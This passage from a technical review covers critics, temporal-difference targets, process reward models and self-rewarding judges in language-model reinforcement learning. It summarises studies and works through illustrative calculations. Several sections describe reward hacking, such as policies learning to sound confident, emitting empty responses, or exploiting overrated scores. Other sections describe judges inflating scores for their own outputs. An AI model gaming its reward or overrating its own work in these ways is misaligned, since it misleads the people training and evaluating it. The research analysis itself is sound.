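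Privileged critics gave the highest training reward in all four of *Le Critique*'s experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid and only had to compare it with the half-filled one. An ordinary critic has to work out whether the half-filled grid still has a solution, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. In a task of predicting program inputs and outputs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO's group average, but a critic that received the three other responses did better than both. Policy and critic lambdas were 1 throughout, so these gains came only from less noise.

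Better predictions do not always help the policy this much. Wei and colleagues also used privileged critics in their language-model runs, and for maths they compared one with an ordinary critic. After 100 steps, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in scores at the last token, and the ordinary one 53%. Yet the two policies' average test scores were within 0.3 points of each other.

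*Le Critique* also proposes a safeguard against a poor critic, called TETHER, which mixes two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average score of the other responses + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at zero. After each batch, the method finds the ρ that would have predicted the scores best and moves the weight towards it. The new weight applies only to the next batch, because using a batch's own scores to set its baseline would bias the update. TETHER beat the ordinary critic in all four tasks tested, though in Sudoku it remained below the group average. *EVPO* uses a switch instead of a mixture and drops the critic whenever the critic's explained variance indicates that it adds noise.

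### A policy lambda just below 1

*Le Critique* also tested bootstrapping itself, using a mixture of reasoning puzzles. Lowering the policy lambda from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward with both ordinary and privileged critics, though each curve averages only two runs.

The two lambdas differ only slightly, but in a response of 8,192 tokens the lower one gives the final score's TD error a weight of 40% at the first token. At 0.95 the weight would be practically zero. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports only a comparison of 0.95 with 1. Such a coarse search can easily miss the useful range, so the failure at 0.95 does not show that all bootstrapping is harmful.

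The gain may not come from the critic's knowledge of individual steps. Suppose that the critic predicts the same value V at every token of a response. All the TD errors except the last are then zero, and with D tokens still to write the advantage is

λᴰ⁻¹ × (final score − V)

In this case, a λ just below 1 only shrinks the updates for early tokens, down to 40% of their λ = 1 size for the first token. That might help by reducing noise, even if the critic's estimates were unrelated to how well the response was going. Training at λ = 1 with the advantages scaled by the same factors would test this explanation.

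### Critics that misjudge individual steps

Heavier bootstrapping needs a critic that can detect when a response gets better or worse. Before the last token, each TD error is the change in the critic's prediction. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these changes with changes in the success rate, measured from repeated continuations at fixed points in each response. A PPO critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. When one solution wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only answer, the success rate fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

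Wang and colleagues changed the critic so that each token adds to or subtracts from a running total, which a logistic function turns into a probability of success. The critic still trains on final outcomes. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. Average maths scores rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The small improvement in direction may not explain such large gains.

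*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reports similar results. It sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether PPO's critic valued the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, so this standard check did not reveal the problem.

### Sampling values instead of learning them

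VinePPO does not use a learned critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy samples K separate continuations, and their average score is the value estimate. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. This has the form of a one-step TD error, but both estimates come from freshly sampled outcomes, so there is no error from a learned critic to propagate. The gradient is unbiased for any K.

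Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used nine continuations. If the chance of success is near 50%, each value has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.24. By comparison, a single final score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The method therefore gets much of the noise reduction that bootstrapping offers, but it requires more sampling.

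Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy and also made training faster overall.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that the estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. Continuing from text fed back into the model can differ slightly from letting the original response continue. The number of extra continuations grows with K and the length of the response. A ten-step maths solution needs about 90. A 64-turn terminal task would need more than 500, and each would have to start from a copy of the computer as it was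 at the turn where the continuation begins.

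## Process reward models trained with temporal-difference targets

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its training labels can come from sampled continuations, like those VinePPO uses to value a reasoning step. The model usually learns from fixed labels, so a wrong score for one step doesn't enter the target for another. Some recent models instead learn from TD targets, which include the model's own score for a later step. An error in that score can spread to earlier steps, as it can in a critic, and the policy may then train on the resulting scores as its reward.

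### What a step label measures

The first process reward models learned from human labels. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites two projects from 2022 and 2023 in which annotators judged the intermediate steps of maths solutions. A cheaper method labels each step with the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this share as a noisy estimate that needs correction.

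Correctness labels and success-rate labels measure different things. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, marking a step correct does not necessarily mean that the solution is on the right path. On a problem that a model almost never solves, a correct first step is labeled 1 but has a success rate near 0. Sampling can also overrate a bad step, because a continuation may reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns.

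The difference between success rates and correctness marks matters for TD learning because correctness marks need not obey the Bellman equation. A success rate obeys it because it is a value under the policy that generates the continuations. But if a correct step comes before a wrong one, the right marks are 1 and then 0.

### The TDRM target

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied TD learning to maths solutions with a correctness label for every step. The target starts as the usual n-step sum, in which the prediction is the model's own score for the solution n steps later.

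The reward r depends on the step's label and on its length l, relative to the longest step, L:

r = a + ½(b − a)[1 + cos(πl/L)]

For a correct step, a = 1 and b = 2, so the reward lies between 1 and 2. For a wrong step, a = 0 and b = −10, so the reward is a penalty of up to 10. The reward is meant to keep the length of the reasoning stable. However, the paper describes the penalty as largest for the longest wrong steps, while its formula makes it largest for the shortest.

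The method then clamps the sum, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. At the last step there is no later score, and the target is the final label. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and the model's score p:

−[target × log p + (1 − target) × log(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest when p equals the average target.

The step rewards and the clamp give predictions little influence on the target. With n = 1, a correct step earns at least 1 and the next score cannot be negative, so the target is always 1. For a wrong step, any penalty of 1 or more outweighs the next score, so the target is 0. The formula gives a penalty below 1 in only about a fifth of the range of possible lengths. At other lengths, the one-step target is identical to the ordinary label.

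With a larger n, the target also includes the labels of later steps. Suppose a correct step earns 1.5, the next step is wrong with a penalty of 5, and γ = 0.9. The two-step target for the correct step is then at most 1.5 − 4.5 + 0.81, which the clamp raises to 0. This low target comes from a recorded label rather than a prediction, and from it the model learns to give a low score to a correct step that comes just before a mistake.

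### Tracing an overrated step back

The following example, which is not a published result, shows where an error can still propagate. A solution has two correct steps followed by three wrong ones, and its final label is 0. The model scores step 5 at 0.8, and further training does not correct this, perhaps because the step reads like a sound conclusion. With n = 1 and γ = 0.9, the scores for the other steps converge to the values below. The last column shows the scores under TD learning with γ = 1 and only the final label.

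| Step | Ordinary step labels | TDRM, penalty of 0.1 | TDRM, penalty of 1 | TD without step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 (wrong, overrated) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the small penalty, the target for step 4 is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, and the target for step 3 is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.46. Both steps look about half right, although they are labeled as wrong. The error stops at step 2, where the "correct" label sets the target to 1. With the larger penalty, the error does not spread beyond step 5.

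If the 0.8 were only a poor starting score, training on the final label would correct step 5, and the next two rounds would correct step 4 and then step 3. The error lasts only if the model cannot fit the final label, as with the critic that could not tell state A from state B.

TDRM therefore has an anchor at every step, whereas a PPO critic usually has one per response. TDRM's results thus provide little evidence about bootstrapping over long stretches without labels.

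### Choosing among many solutions

In best-of-N selection, a reward model scores N solutions to a problem and picks the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues compared TDRM with models that learned ordinary labels for every step or for the final answer only. These are the percentages of correct choices on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems:

| Reward model built on | N | Final label only | Ordinary step labels | TDRM |
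|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

TDRM outperforms the model trained on ordinary step labels by at most 2.2 percentage points, or 11 problems, and in one of the four settings it gets six fewer problems right. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 6.6%, but that is relative to the model trained only on final labels.

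The score of 58.4 also depends on the choice of n, which the paper varied for the DeepSeek-based model:

| n | Best of 128 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

At N = 1,024, the two-step version ties with ordinary step labels. The three-step version, which Zhang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, leads by three problems. No value of n is best in both columns. Differences this small could easily come from chance in training, so the evidence for a benefit from TD targets is weak. TDRM scored 73.2 on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, and the model with ordinary step labels scored 71.3.

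Best-of-N selection also cannot reveal every bias. If a model overrates all solutions to a problem by the same amount, the highest-scoring solution does not change.

### Why smooth scores need not be accurate

Zhang and colleagues present temporal consistency as a sign of a reliable reward model. TDRM's mean TD error was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for the model with ordinary step labels. But TD training pulls each score towards its TD target, so a smaller TD error mainly shows that the training worked as designed. As with critics, the scores can have large errors even when the TD error is small.

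A short calculation, again an illustration, shows that the measure can even favour the worse model. Suppose that a solution starts with a 50% chance of success. One step raises the chance to 80% or lowers it to 20%, equally often, and then the result arrives. With γ = 1 and no reward before the result, two models compare like this:

| Model | Total size of TD errors | Total squared TD error |
|---|---|---|
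| Always gives the correct chance | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The model that ignores the decisive step has the smaller total absolute TD error, and squaring the errors only makes the two models' totals equal. Any model's TD errors add up to the result minus its first score, so their absolute values cannot total less than the size of that difference. A constant score reaches this minimum, while accurate scores have to change whenever a step matters, which can make their total larger.

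Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, provides an experimental check. The method starts with an ordinary preference-trained reward model and teaches it to predict, at every token, its own score for the finished response. One extra loss pulls each token's score towards the next token's score, like a one-step TD target. Another pulls it towards the final score, like a Monte Carlo target. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with each loss alone and measured how often the model picked the preferred response of a pair after reading only half of each:

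| Extra loss | Weight | Mean squared change per token | Accuracy halfway | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.98 | 53.4% | 92.6% |
| TD-like | 0.1 | 0.05 | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| TD-like | 3 | 0.01 | 82.1% | 91.5% |
| TD-like | 10 | 0.01 | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| Monte Carlo-like | 0.01 | 0.65 | 77.9% | 92.7% |

At a weight of 0.1, the TD-like loss removed more than 99% of the squared change between tokens but raised halfway accuracy by less than 8 points. With the Monte Carlo-like loss, the changes were 13 times as large, but accuracy was 17 points higher. A larger weight on the TD-like loss raised accuracy to 82.1%, so bootstrapped targets can train a reward model to give useful intermediate scores. However, smoothness doesn't show whether those scores are useful, since the models with weights of 3 and 10 are equally smooth but differ in accuracy by more than 5 points.

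Combining both losses gave 84.7%. Nikulkov also tried the method of *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025), which trains classifiers of unfinished text with λ-weighted targets, on six base models. The combined loss was more accurate halfway through the text on all six. A version for maths was also tested on finding the first wrong step in a solution, which requires more than smoothness. It scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the best rival trained only on outcomes, which scored 43.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with step labels scored 73.5.

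### TD targets anchored only at the outcome

Step labels are hard to define for an agent shopping on a website, where a wrong click may do no harm because the agent can go back. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore trained a process reward model from outcomes alone. This removes the anchors that stopped the error in the example. Their targets use GAE with λ = 0.95, and the target for the last step is the actual outcome. Another loss term trains the model to predict how much each step changes the chance of success.

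As defined in the paper, the target also includes about 5% of the same step's current score. An error in that score therefore feeds back into its own target, but a share this small slows the correction only slightly. Episodes are short, with at most 6 rounds in the shopping task and 20 in the others. At λ = 0.95, the last TD error still has a weight of 77% at the first of 6 steps and 38% at the first of 20, so bootstrapping can do much less harm than in a response of thousands of tokens.

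Xi and colleagues report that training with TD targets gave better results than training with Monte Carlo labels and required fewer sampled tokens. With 64 candidates, the TD model scored 74.0 in the shopping task, compared with 72.0 for the Monte Carlo model, and 74.7 in maths, compared with 65.0. The Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens for the shopping task and 1.5 times as many for maths.

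However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo label for a step is 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. A step with a true success rate of 10% gets a label of 1 about 81% of the time, so these labels are far too optimistic before training begins. The TD model also learned from 16 complete attempts per task, while the Monte Carlo labels covered the steps of only one attempt. A cleaner test would train both models on the same 16 attempts and change only λ, from 0.95 to 1.

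*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) trains a model to predict from recent camera images whether a robot will complete its task. It uses one-step targets: each prediction is trained to match a target network's prediction at the next step, and only the final one is trained on the actual outcome. The paper proves that an ideal version learns the exact probability of success. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function of the full history and that each prediction is fitted exactly to the next, working backwards from the outcome. The real model sees only a limited window of images and cannot fit every target exactly, so a lasting error late in an episode can still reach earlier predictions.

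### Scores against sampled success rates

A direct test for bias compares a model's scores with the success rates of fresh continuations. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) ran this test on process reward models trained on fixed labels in *Know What You Don't Know*. For one leading model, the typical error was about 0.32 on MATH-500 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.49 on solutions by a much weaker Llama model. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the error reached 0.64 for one generator, and nearly all of it was overestimation.

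Part of this gap arises because the model was trained to score whether steps were correct, without information about which language model would continue the solution. When Park and colleagues retrained its output layer on sampled success rates, the error fell from 0.64 to 0.26.

Later work extended the test. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same reward model with six generators and found that recalibration helped the weakest ones most. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) took labels from 16 continuations per sample and achieved a mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.167 for a quantile-regression method like Park and colleagues'.

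None of these tests includes a TD-trained model. Zhang et al. and Xi et al. report how well their models choose or guide solutions, but not how far the models' scores are from sampled success rates. Fixed labels alone can produce large overestimates, but it is not known whether TD targets increase or reduce them.

### A biased reward and a biased baseline

An equal error can do more harm in a reward model than in a critic. Shan and colleagues explain that a value estimate used as a baseline leaves the policy's average objective unchanged, while a process reward becomes part of the objective. They consider process reward models highly susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores without getting better at the task.

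Suppose that, from the same point in a solution, careful reasoning succeeds 70% of the time and confident-sounding reasoning 50%. A critic with a policy lambda of 1 subtracts the same number from both results, so careful reasoning keeps its 0.2 lead even if that number is wrong. But if the reward comes from a reward model that scores careful reasoning at 0.7 and confident-sounding reasoning at 0.9, the policy learns to sound confident. A critic can also mislead the policy when the policy lambda is below 1, but unlike a fixed reward model, it keeps learning from actual scores, which helps correct its errors.

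In one of Nikulkov's experiments, a single frozen model supplied both the baseline and the reward for PPO. Its scores for unfinished text were the baseline, and its score for the finished response was the reward. This reduced peak memory by 27%, with validation scores comparable to ordinary PPO's. Because λ was set to 1, errors in the intermediate scores could only add noise to the gradient, while errors in the final score changed the objective the policy was trained on.

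Zhang and colleagues limited the danger by giving TDRM's score a weight of 0.2 and an automatic check of the answer a weight of 0.8. The score came from a single late step of each response. In the example above, careful reasoning would then receive an average reward of 0.70 and confident reasoning 0.58, so training would still favor careful reasoning.

The small weight on TDRM's scores does not limit the effect of their errors when all seven responses to a prompt are wrong, because the policy was trained with GRPO. The answer check gives all seven the same reward, so only TDRM's scores distinguish them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.2. The policy then learns from TDRM's ranking of the wrong answers as strongly as if TDRM were the only reward. At a success rate of 10%, this happens for about 48% of prompts.

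The paper's main table compares this combination with each of the other rewards used alone. It does not include the comparison that would isolate TD, which is the answer check combined with an ordinary process reward model. An appendix adds results for a process reward model alone, apparently the TD-trained one. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Policy | Ordinary process model alone | TD-trained model alone | Answer check alone | TD-trained model and answer check |
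|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 37.8 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.6 | 27.5 | 44.9 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.4 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 67.4 |

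The combination has the highest average for every policy, but some of its leads are fragile. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of its 2.7-point lead over the answer check comes from getting four more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right.

When a process reward model was the only reward, the TD-trained model did worse than the ordinary one for four policies, better for three and equally well for one. Its worst result was 27.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is below that policy's score before training. This drop is consistent with the policy having learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates, though the paper doesn't examine the cause.

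*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports reward hacking with a process reward model trained on ground-truth labels, so the problem does not require TD targets. But TD training can spread an overestimate from one step to earlier steps, which gives the policy more places to exploit it.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on how many scores are added together. Wu and colleagues give the robot a reward at every step, equal to the predicted chance of success minus 1. Without the subtraction, a robot could collect more reward by taking longer. Overestimating the chance of success by 0.05 at each of 200 steps still adds 10 to the return.

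One remedy is to keep training the reward model on the outcomes of the robot's latest attempts. If the policy moves towards states that the model overrates, the resulting failures become training data, much as they would for a critic. In real-world tests under unfamiliar conditions, policies trained this way outperformed those trained with a fixed reward model by 15–20%.

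## Reward models and judges trained on their own verdicts

Some reward models learn from their own labels. Many of these are judges, language models that read a response and write a verdict, such as a score out of 5. A self-trained judge labels a response using its own verdict on that response, whereas a critic's TD target uses its value estimate for the next state. An error in the judge's verdict therefore stays with that response unless something external reduces it.

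### How much of the label comes from outside

The calculations in this part are illustrations, not published results. Suppose that each label is a mixture, with a share a from an accurate outside source and the rest from the judge's current score. If the judge fits the labels exactly, then after one round

new error = (1 − a) × old error

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − a, just as the TD recursion multiplies an error common to all states by γ. Halving the error takes 7 rounds at a = 0.1 and 69 at a = 0.01. At a = 0, the label equals the score, so training leaves the error unchanged, with no discount to shrink it and no final reward to replace it.

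The error grows only if training rounds add new bias. If every round adds a small bias d, for example because the judge scores long answers too highly, the error levels off at d/a. With d = 0.02 and a = 0.1, that limit is 0.2. With a = 0, the error passes 0.2 after ten rounds and keeps rising.

Many methods also turn the judge's opinion into a hard label, which records only the likelier verdict. Suppose a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one and gives the wrong one a 60% chance of being better. A soft label keeps the 60%, while a hard label turns it into 100%. The table shows the judge's confidence in the wrong verdict:

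| Round | Soft labels, a = 0 | Soft labels, a = 0.1 | Hard labels, a = 0 | Hard labels, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% | 100% | 90% |

If 10% of the labels come from outside the model, they slowly correct the soft labels but not the hard ones. With hard labels, the verdict flips only if more than half come from outside.

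Hard labels can also improve a judge. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in the right verdict on 75 of 100 comparisons and 60% confident in the wrong one on the other 25. A single sampled verdict is then right 55% of the time. After one round of training on hard labels, which record only the verdict the judge favors, its average score rises to 75%. But the judge is now certain of its 25 mistakes, and more training on its own verdicts won't correct them.

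### Judges that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote those judgments, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the responses the way human annotators had.

Each round of self-training then had three steps:

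1. The model wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. It scored each response out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The best and worst responses formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

The pairs trained the model to answer, not to score, so training on its own verdicts changed its judging only indirectly, through the weights both roles shared.

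Human rankings of held-out responses provided an outside test of the judge. It agreed with people on the order of 65.1% of pairs when trained only on human-written answers, and 78.7% once human-ranked judging examples were added. Two rounds of self-training raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%, so the human-ranked examples account for 13.6 points of the gain and self-training for 3. But in the last round, the share of responses with a perfect 5 from the judge that people had also ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

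Training used no new human labels after the start, but within each round the researchers decided when to stop by having a different model, Claude 2, compare responses. Average response length still grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain part of the improvement, and that they could not tell from three versions of one model where the process ends.

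*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained the judge on its own verdicts. The model, Llama 3 8B, judged each response up to 11 times. For each prompt, the method selected the response whose scores varied most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", then compared pairs of judgments of that response and decided which was more accurate. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair for training the judge. The model had first been trained on human-ranked judging examples, and only the first two of the four rounds trained the judge.

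| Round | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 57.7% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 63.0% | 39.4% |

The policy improved in every round, according to a GPT-4 judge, but the model's judging of human-ranked responses ended about where it began. The paper suggests that the model's own responses had become too different from the human-ranked ones. On responses like its own, the model's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 64.5% on one test and from 51.5% to 57.4% on another.

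Two biases grew quickly in the meta-judge. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, the rate at which it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The judge was then trained on these choices, and its average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

A uniform rise in scores would not change the ranking of responses, but the scale stops at 5, so crowding near the top makes it harder to separate good responses from better ones. The judge's use of scores such as 4.75 and 4.9 partly offset this, although its instructions implied whole numbers. The paper attributes the lack of further progress in the third round to the positional bias.

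An outside judge is not always better than the model itself. Replacing the model's own scores with those of a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered the first-round win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%, perhaps because that reward model also favoured long answers. The original method limited length with a fixed rule that chose the shortest of the responses with nearly the highest score.

### Agreement in place of labels

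Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, used a judge's agreement with itself over time as the label. Their reward model reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. It does this eight times for each comparison. The label comes from adding two averages, one of the eight current verdicts and one of the labels the comparison received earlier in training:

label = sign of (average current verdict + average past label)

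A verdict of +1 stands for the second response and −1 for the first. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response and three favour the second, so their average is −0.25. If the past labels were +1, +1 and −1, their average is +0.33, and the new label is +1 despite the current majority. Verdicts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get −1. If the two averages cancel, the comparison gets no reward in that round. Among critiques that reach the labelled verdict, those most similar in meaning to the rest get a bonus of 0.1.

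Past labels keep the target stable but make early mistakes hard to correct. When a comparison has one past label, the eight current verdicts can cancel that label if they all disagree with it, but they can't reverse it. The share of labels that matched human preferences still rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Some of that rise may have occurred because contested comparisons received a label of zero and dropped out.

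The outside tests were five benchmarks of human or carefully checked preferences. These are average scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority of current verdicts | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4 |

Without its memory of past labels, the method made the model slightly worse than it was before training. The full method beat training on human labels, but it also included the critique bonus. Without the bonus, training on self-made labels scored 0.3 points lower than training on human labels for this model and 0.5 points higher for a smaller one, so the two kinds of labels were about equally useful.

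Liang and colleagues used human labels only to filter the training data. Before training, they removed every comparison on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This focused training on comparisons where the model was sometimes or always wrong, but it did not correct any verdicts. Without the labels, they could not have distinguished unanimous correct verdicts from unanimous mistakes.

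The remaining wrong labels did little harm. When the researchers removed them and retrained, the average moved from 73.5 to 73.3. About 9.5% of labels were wrong late in training, so a judge can evidently tolerate that many, at least over four passes through the data.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* applies the idea to the steps of a maths solution. A base language model reads a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step, and the method records the probability the model gives to those signs. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second. The guess that the first error is in step 2 then gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the guess that there is no error gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The reward model is the same language model with a small set of added weights, and it learns to choose the most probable guesses.

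The method scores about 13 solutions together, so its guesses for earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. As a result, the total score became very high if every solution got the same label, such as "no error" or "wrong from the first step", a failure much like that of Samuel's checkers program. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two categories.

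The training also had to reward the model for staying uncertain. With too little of this reward, the model's guesses became almost fully certain by step 400 and reached the highest joint scores of any setting. The paper warns that such a model may have fitted quirks of the scoring instead of learning to find errors. In this kind of training, the loss can therefore look best when the labels are wrong.

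The outside test used human annotations of the first wrong step. On four sets of problems, the trained model scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than the base model did when judging each solution separately. On the hardest set, it still found the first error in only 34% of flawed solutions, up from 19% for the base model. In picking the best of eight solutions, it averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for a model that differed only in using human step labels.

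Policy training lasted longer when the only reward came from the unsupervised model rather than the supervised one. For one 7-billion-parameter policy, training with the supervised model collapsed around iteration 30, when the policy began to produce empty responses. With the unsupervised model, the policy avoided failure until about iteration 100, when it began stopping after a single step. Adding an automatic answer check for 10% of the data did not prevent reward hacking in every run. The researchers do not fully know why the unsupervised model was more robust.

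The base model supplies the scores throughout, so its errors pass into the reward model once and do not feed back into the scores. The same is true in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025). A frozen model writes ten answers to each question, each starting with a different first token. The method ranks them by confidence, measured as the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the final answer. A reward model learns from this ranking, and PPO then trains the policy on the reward model's scores.

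The results resemble the calculation in which hard labels raise accuracy from 55% to 75%. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 53.7% of problems with one answer and 58.5% when it wrote ten and kept the one it was most confident in. After training, it solved 58.6% with a single answer. Much of the gain may therefore have already been present in the model's own ranking, and training made it available with one answer instead of ten.

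Training on confidence produced less accurate reward models than training on human preferences. On a benchmark of human-labelled pairs of maths answers, the self-trained models chose correctly 76% and 81% of the time, while those trained on human preferences scored about 97%. But high accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a useful reward, since PPO with one of the human-preference models lowered the Qwen model's GSM8K score to 46.8%.

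Van Niekerk and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training with PPO improved calibration in four of six tests, while training with DPO on the same rankings worsened it in five of the six, which is the risk of hard labels. They warn that training may reinforce confidently wrong answers, and they leave repeated rounds of training to future work.

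### Self-assessment that drifts from quality

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. Without training the models further, they asked them to translate sentences, then criticise and revise the translations for ten rounds. A revision replaced the old version only if the model gave it a higher score.

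A human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba to English for each model before the first revision and after the tenth, on a scale from −25 to 0. This was the average self-bias:

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores did not measurably improve, so the models were giving higher scores to translations of the same quality. In one case, GPT-4 and the human rater both gave the first version −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0, while the rater still gave it −11. The revised texts were more fluent according to a separate automatic measure, and the models may have been partly rewarding that fluency.

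The rule for accepting revisions helps explain the rise. A revision can score higher because it is better or because the model overrates it, and the rule accepts both kinds. The same effect makes the highest of several noisy action values too high in Q-learning. Xu and colleagues also tested for this effect in the first steps of a self-rewarding method, where a model generates several translations and picks the one it rates best. For LLaMA 2 7B, self-bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. A model then trained on its picks would learn from the translations it had overrated most.

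External feedback reduced self-bias, and translation quality rose with each revision. The feedback came from a separate model with access to a correct translation, and it gave the location, severity and type of each error but not how to fix it. Self-bias also varied with model size. It levelled off after about five rounds in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 but kept rising in the two smaller versions.

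Later work on reasoning models raises a similar concern about long self-training. Liang and colleagues call methods like the one in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) fragile, because a reward tied so closely to the policy is easy to hack and the model can fit noisy labels early. In their own tests, majority voting brought only small gains, which they attribute to growing bias in the labels late in training. On one of the five benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.8 to 74.2.

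The reported gains and the reported drift come from different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many of the gains came from one to four rounds with a judge that was right more often than wrong at the start, a condition under which hard labels help. Several also depended on a rule that the model could not influence, such as a length limit, a penalty for uniform labels or a stopping point chosen by another model. The self-refinement test ran for ten rounds without such a rule, on translation from languages in which the models were weak.

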